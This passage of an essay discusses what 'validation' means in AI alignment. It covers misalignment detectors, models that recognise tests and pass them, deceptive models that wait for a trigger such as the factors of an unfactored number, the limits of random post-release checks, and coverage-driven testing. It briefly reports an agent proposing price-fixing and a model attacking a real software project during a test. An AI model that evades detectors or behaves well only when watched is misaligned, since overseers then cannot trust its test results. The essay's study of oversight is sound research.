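He suggests that several decent detectors could together be as good as one excellent detector if they are independent. In the unfavourable case, passing seven independent detectors of that quality would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 56%. But if aligned models pass each detector 90% of the time and misaligned models 45%, developers would have to train about 118 models on average to get one that passed all seven. That might be feasible if the ideas concerned only a short final stage of training, but hardly feasible if each idea required training a new leading model. The detectors might also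 not be independent, because a model that recognises tests could pass all seven for that reason.

One commenter objected that the training ideas aren't independent, since many of them will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep going until a model passes will eventually get a passing model either way, so the chance that it is aligned is still 10%.

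Developers could learn more by counting their failures. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If one model fails before the next passes, the chance is 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. A developer who reports only that the final model passed leaves out the number of failures, which is the most informative part of the record. The person who replied to this commenter, presumably MacDermott, agreed that testing helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

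Another commenter, dil-leik-og, in *All of dil-leik-og's Comments + Replies*, denied that keeping the detector out of training is fundamentally better, arguing that both methods change which models developers are likely to get and that ordinary training may already favour or disfavour whatever the detector measures. Developers should therefore weigh how much they learn from a pass against how many models will pass, given how many times they can retrain. MacDermott replied that the two had discussed this at length elsewhere and that he "was not convinced".

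The objection is right that the difference is one of degree. MacDermott himself says that developers don't normally pick ideas at random. They choose the next idea based on which earlier models scored well, and try to raise the score as high as they can. Stone called for a second layer of cross-validation because of this problem, and a long enough search of this kind would come close to training against the detector. MacDermott replies that in practice developers overfit a validation set far less than a training set. The new ImageNet test set showed this for image classifiers, but those models could not recognise a test and change their behaviour.

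### How accurate is the detector?

MacDermott uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense, to mean choosing between models with a measure that was not used in training. His argument shows why such a measure is worth keeping. A detector can provide evidence about a model that was not trained to satisfy it, but training the model to satisfy the detector may remove much of that evidence.

But the detector's 90% accuracy is an assumption of the example. If half of the misaligned models passed because they recognised the test, a model that passed would have a 17% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. If misaligned models passed as often as aligned ones, the figure would be 10%, and the detector would be worthless. The developers would see more models pass and might think their training ideas had improved.

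To measure a misalignment detector's accuracy, developers would need models already known to be aligned or misaligned. They could deliberately train some models to misbehave and count how many the detector caught. This would give a held-out score for the detector, with the usual weaknesses of such scores. Deliberately misaligned models may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned without anyone noticing and has learned to hide it. And nobody has a collection of highly capable models known to be aligned.

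An engineer validating the detector would check whether models that pass it also behave well where people will use them. Psychologists checked employment tests the same way, by following up the people who had been hired. Follow-up is harder for alignment because the failures people most fear are rare, and a company can't safely wait for them to happen.

### The philosopher who leaves the room

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to identify the main source of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky expects such an AI to think in concepts so unlike ours that nobody could reliably express human goals in them. Wentworth gave this view a 10% to 20% chance of being right.

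Commenters on the post discussed an extreme example, an AI that represents the whole world as quantum fields. Suppose developers train it to predict a philosopher's judgements, so that it will later act in ways the philosopher would approve of. It might learn to model the philosopher's beliefs, or it might learn to predict the sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher sits. Both methods give the right answers during training. After the philosopher leaves the room, the second method predicts sounds that have nothing to do with ethics.

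One of the two main commenters, writing as a machine-learning engineer, replied that standard practice already deals with this. If a model does badly on the "dev" set (another name for a validation set), developers change its settings and retrain it. "I highly recommend brushing up on it," the engineer added, in case the other commenter had forgotten or never learned this. The engineer also restated the worry in more familiar terms, as a hidden distribution shift caused by when the data was generated.

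The other commenter had also implemented machine-learning models and had used the phrase "validation set" in an earlier reply. The objection was that the training, validation and test sets usually come from the same source, and are often parts of one dataset. If the philosopher is in the room throughout the data, the sound waves predict the judgements equally well in all three sets. Developers had the same problem with CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of every held-out level.

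The other commenter added that the engineer's restatement was close but slightly understated the problem. After release, nobody supplies the philosopher's judgements, so there are no labels to compare the AI's answers with.

After clearing this up, they still disagreed. The engineer thought that such a failure would come very late in AI development, if at all, and would be obvious because the model would do worse on new data. The company would then lose money and fix the fault. The other commenter was imagining a model that performs well by every available measure but whose aims have diverged from what people would approve of. They disagreed mainly about how likely such a model is and whether anyone would notice the problem.

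Vocabulary caused some of the trouble. The engineer considered a model to be "generalizing properly" if it did well on examples it had not trained on, while the other commenter also required it to do well in situations the data did not represent. Both used "validation set" in the same sense, though, and neither used "validation" to mean a check against users' needs. The documented misunderstanding was about how much the other person knew, and the next reply corrected it.

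### Checking answers at random after release

The engineer had suggested earlier that someone could always be present to oversee the system. A version that takes less work is to check a random sample of its answers after release. A 2020 discussion had already examined that idea.

The debate began with *Learning the prior* (2020), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to rely less on how a model generalises. Suppose we have two weeks of figures for an epidemic and want a forecast for the next two. A model trained on the past figures might extend them in a strange way. Christiano would instead have people forecast a random sample of the new data points, helped by background assumptions that a model has learned from the old data. A second model would learn to imitate those forecasts and predict the rest. Any generalisation from old data to new would then come from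 human judgement.

Christiano described the second model's task as predicting examples from the same population as its training data. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was not fully persuaded, because a deceptive model could care more about the cases that people will act on than about those used in training, and might be able to tell them apart. For instance, it could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular number too large for anyone to factor yet, which would show that it was no longer in training. Hubinger thought the proposal's real advantage was "verifiability", meaning that people can check any answer against the one that a human with the same background assumptions would give. Checking randomly chosen answers gives a fair sample of how the model behaves in use.

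A commenter asked Hubinger how random checks differ from evaluating the model on a validation set. Hubinger answered that validation data normally resemble the training data, whereas random checks are useful for safety only if the checked answers resemble the unchecked answers that people are going to rely on. He accepted the commenter's summary that the model will probably score well if the validation data match the training data, but that the score gives some information about safety if they match the data in use.

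Much of this dispute was therefore about words, as the commenter acknowledged while objecting to new jargon where machine learning already had adequate terms. But the exchange also produced a useful distinction between three reasons why the spam filter's real failure rate differs from the measured one: sampling error, distribution shift, and the gap between label and need. A random sample of the filter's current mail removes the distribution shift for the period it covers. It doesn't remove the gap between label and need, because the checker may share the labeller's opinion of newsletters.

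Two substantive points remained. The first was that Hubinger would also accept an answer without a separate human forecast if the model could justify it convincingly. The commenter was surprised that he would assume that whatever convinces a person is true. The second, which Hubinger himself noted, was that random checks guarantee only average behaviour. If people check 1% of answers and a model gives 100 bad ones, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But if the model gives only one bad answer, they have a 99% chance of missing it, and that answer could be enough to cause a disaster.

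### Methods from chips and vehicles

Yoav Hollander comes to alignment from engineering. He helped originate coverage-driven verification, which became a standard method for checking computer chips, and he has worked for years on testing self-driving cars at the company Foretellix. In June 2025 he brought the approach to LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, and he expanded on it in a series of posts in 2026.

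Coverage-driven verification starts with many simulated runs. Engineers can't write every test by hand, and Foretellix (2016) explains that randomness is the easiest way to vary the runs. But random runs may repeat common situations thousands of times and never produce a rare one. Engineers therefore list the features that matter, such as the manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the weather, and divide the possible combinations into "buckets". They record which buckets the runs have reached and direct further runs at the empty ones.

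*Coverage-Driven Alignment* (2026) applies this to language models. Anthropic had reported good results from training its model Claude on material that explains why it should behave in certain ways, but acknowledged that it couldn't list every scenario. Hollander proposes mapping situations by features such as what someone asks the model to do, who is asking, and how the model should react. Developers would use the map to decide which examples to train on and which tests to run.

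Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent for purchasing. Its map has 12 kinds of request, five kinds of person or program that might make them, and four levels of human oversight, which makes 240 buckets. The company runs 50,000 tests, and the agent behaves well in 99.9% of them. The map might still show 30 empty buckets, including the one in which another company's AI agent proposes fixing prices while nobody is watching. The overall score would not reveal that gap. Hollander wants developers to report untested situations as a remaining risk instead of leaving them out.

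The map can't show a feature that nobody has thought of. If the purchasing company forgot to include language as a feature, all 240 buckets could be filled with only English conversations. The definition of a novelty in EASA's aviation guidance reflects the same limit. Hollander proposes to keep revising the map, so that after each failure developers add features and tests as well as repair the fault.

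In 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, Hollander suggested a procedure for repairing a model's training:

1. Go back to the last saved version of the model from before the problem arose.
2. Try an improved way of training from that point.
3. Test the result under the kind of pressure that caused the original misconduct.
4. Repeat until the result is good enough.
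5. Continue training, and check periodically that the assumptions behind the repair still hold.

MacDermott's argument applies to the fourth step. Each repetition selects for a model that passes, so the tests gradually lose their value as independent evidence. Hollander does require verification to be independent. In practice that would mean keeping some situations and judges out of the repair work and using them only at the end.

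Hollander calls his proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result", and has written that he doesn't know how closely it resembles what AI companies already do internally. In *When is misalignment just a bug*, he is fairly confident that his field's tools can help with many misalignments but much less confident about strategic deception. There is no reason for a car to drive better when it recognises a test track, but a model with evaluation awareness might behave well in every test bucket and act differently elsewhere. Hollander's methods seem best suited to models that are mostly aligned already and fail in unusual situations.

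### Who says what the system is for?

Most of what Hollander describes is verification, although his field calls the whole activity "verification and validation". Developers would compare a model's behaviour with a written standard. For a general-purpose model, the standard is a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, together with instructions from the business that deploys the model and from the user. To validate the model, someone would also have to ask whether that standard describes what people need.

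For ordinary systems, engineers know whom to ask about users' needs. An airline can explain what its pilots need from a collapse detector, and a hospital can explain what its nurses need. A comment on *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, apparently by Hollander, says his proposal is mostly meant for similar cases, in which an organisation deploys an AI for a particular job, such as a medical AI or a delivery robot. That organisation becomes the "identifiable principal", the party whose purposes the system serves and who can answer for them. A narrower job also makes the map of situations much easier to draw.

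He also thinks one reason carmakers test thoroughly is that they can be held liable for accidents. If similar rules applied to AI, a deployer's coverage map could be evidence that the deployer had taken reasonable care. He considers finding such an incentive part of the problem to be solved, since a good method is of little use if nobody has a reason to pay for it.

However, the deployer isn't always the right party to ask. The health systems that used the cost algorithm were its customers and could have said they wanted to reduce spending, but nobody consulted the patients who missed out on extra care. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, the project's maintainer was neither its user nor its deployer. A statement of need written by the deployer alone could leave out such people's needs, and every test based on it would then leave them out too.

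A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for things that conflict with one another, and sometimes with their own long-term interests, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed. The company that makes such a model can write a general standard, but it also profits from the model's popularity. Legislators and regulators could set limits to protect third parties, but they can hardly describe what every user needs. It might work to leave general limits to the law and the model's maker, and to make each deployer responsible for stating what its own application needs and testing the model against that. Private users who ask a chatbot for advice have no deployer other than the company, so their needs would remain the hardest to state.

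### Is the double meaning harmless?

There is good evidence that researchers know both meanings of "validation". Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh state that a test score estimates future error only if the test examples come from the population of interest, and call this "a big assumption, that's usually wrong". Both commenters in the argument about the philosopher knew what a validation set was. So did Hubinger and his critic, who found common ground within a few replies. The confusion might therefore not matter, if researchers can also tell from the context which meaning a writer intends.

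People can use these words loosely without obvious harm. On LessWrong, for example, the page for posts tagged *Verification* lists MacDermott's "Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one", Hollander's introduction to verification and validation, and work on mathematical proofs about models. These posts cover three different activities, but a reader who opened all of them would probably not confuse them for long.

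The exchanges do include some misunderstandings. The engineer wrongly thought the other commenter might not know about validation sets. Hubinger's critic had to read the post several times to understand what Hubinger was claiming about populations and data, and Hubinger offered to make the post clearer. The participants lost some time through these mistakes and, in the first case, a little goodwill.

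Nobody in either exchange mistook a good held-out score for proof that a system does what people need, so the exchanges don't show that alignment researchers make this mistake. The engineer came closest, by offering a dev set as the answer to a worry about situations outside the data, but then considered distribution shift and argued that companies would notice the failure. That empirical claim may be wrong, but it doesn't rest on confusing the two senses of "validation".

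The risk is probably greater when researchers' words reach people who don't share their training. Surveys of medical papers have found mixed usage even among specialists, but haven't shown how often it misleads readers. Kästner's objection shows that experts who know both meanings can still disagree about which one fits a held-out test. A minister who reads that a company has "validated its model against a misalignment detector" could reasonably conclude that the model is safe to use, even though the chance that it was aligned would be 50% in MacDermott's favourable example.
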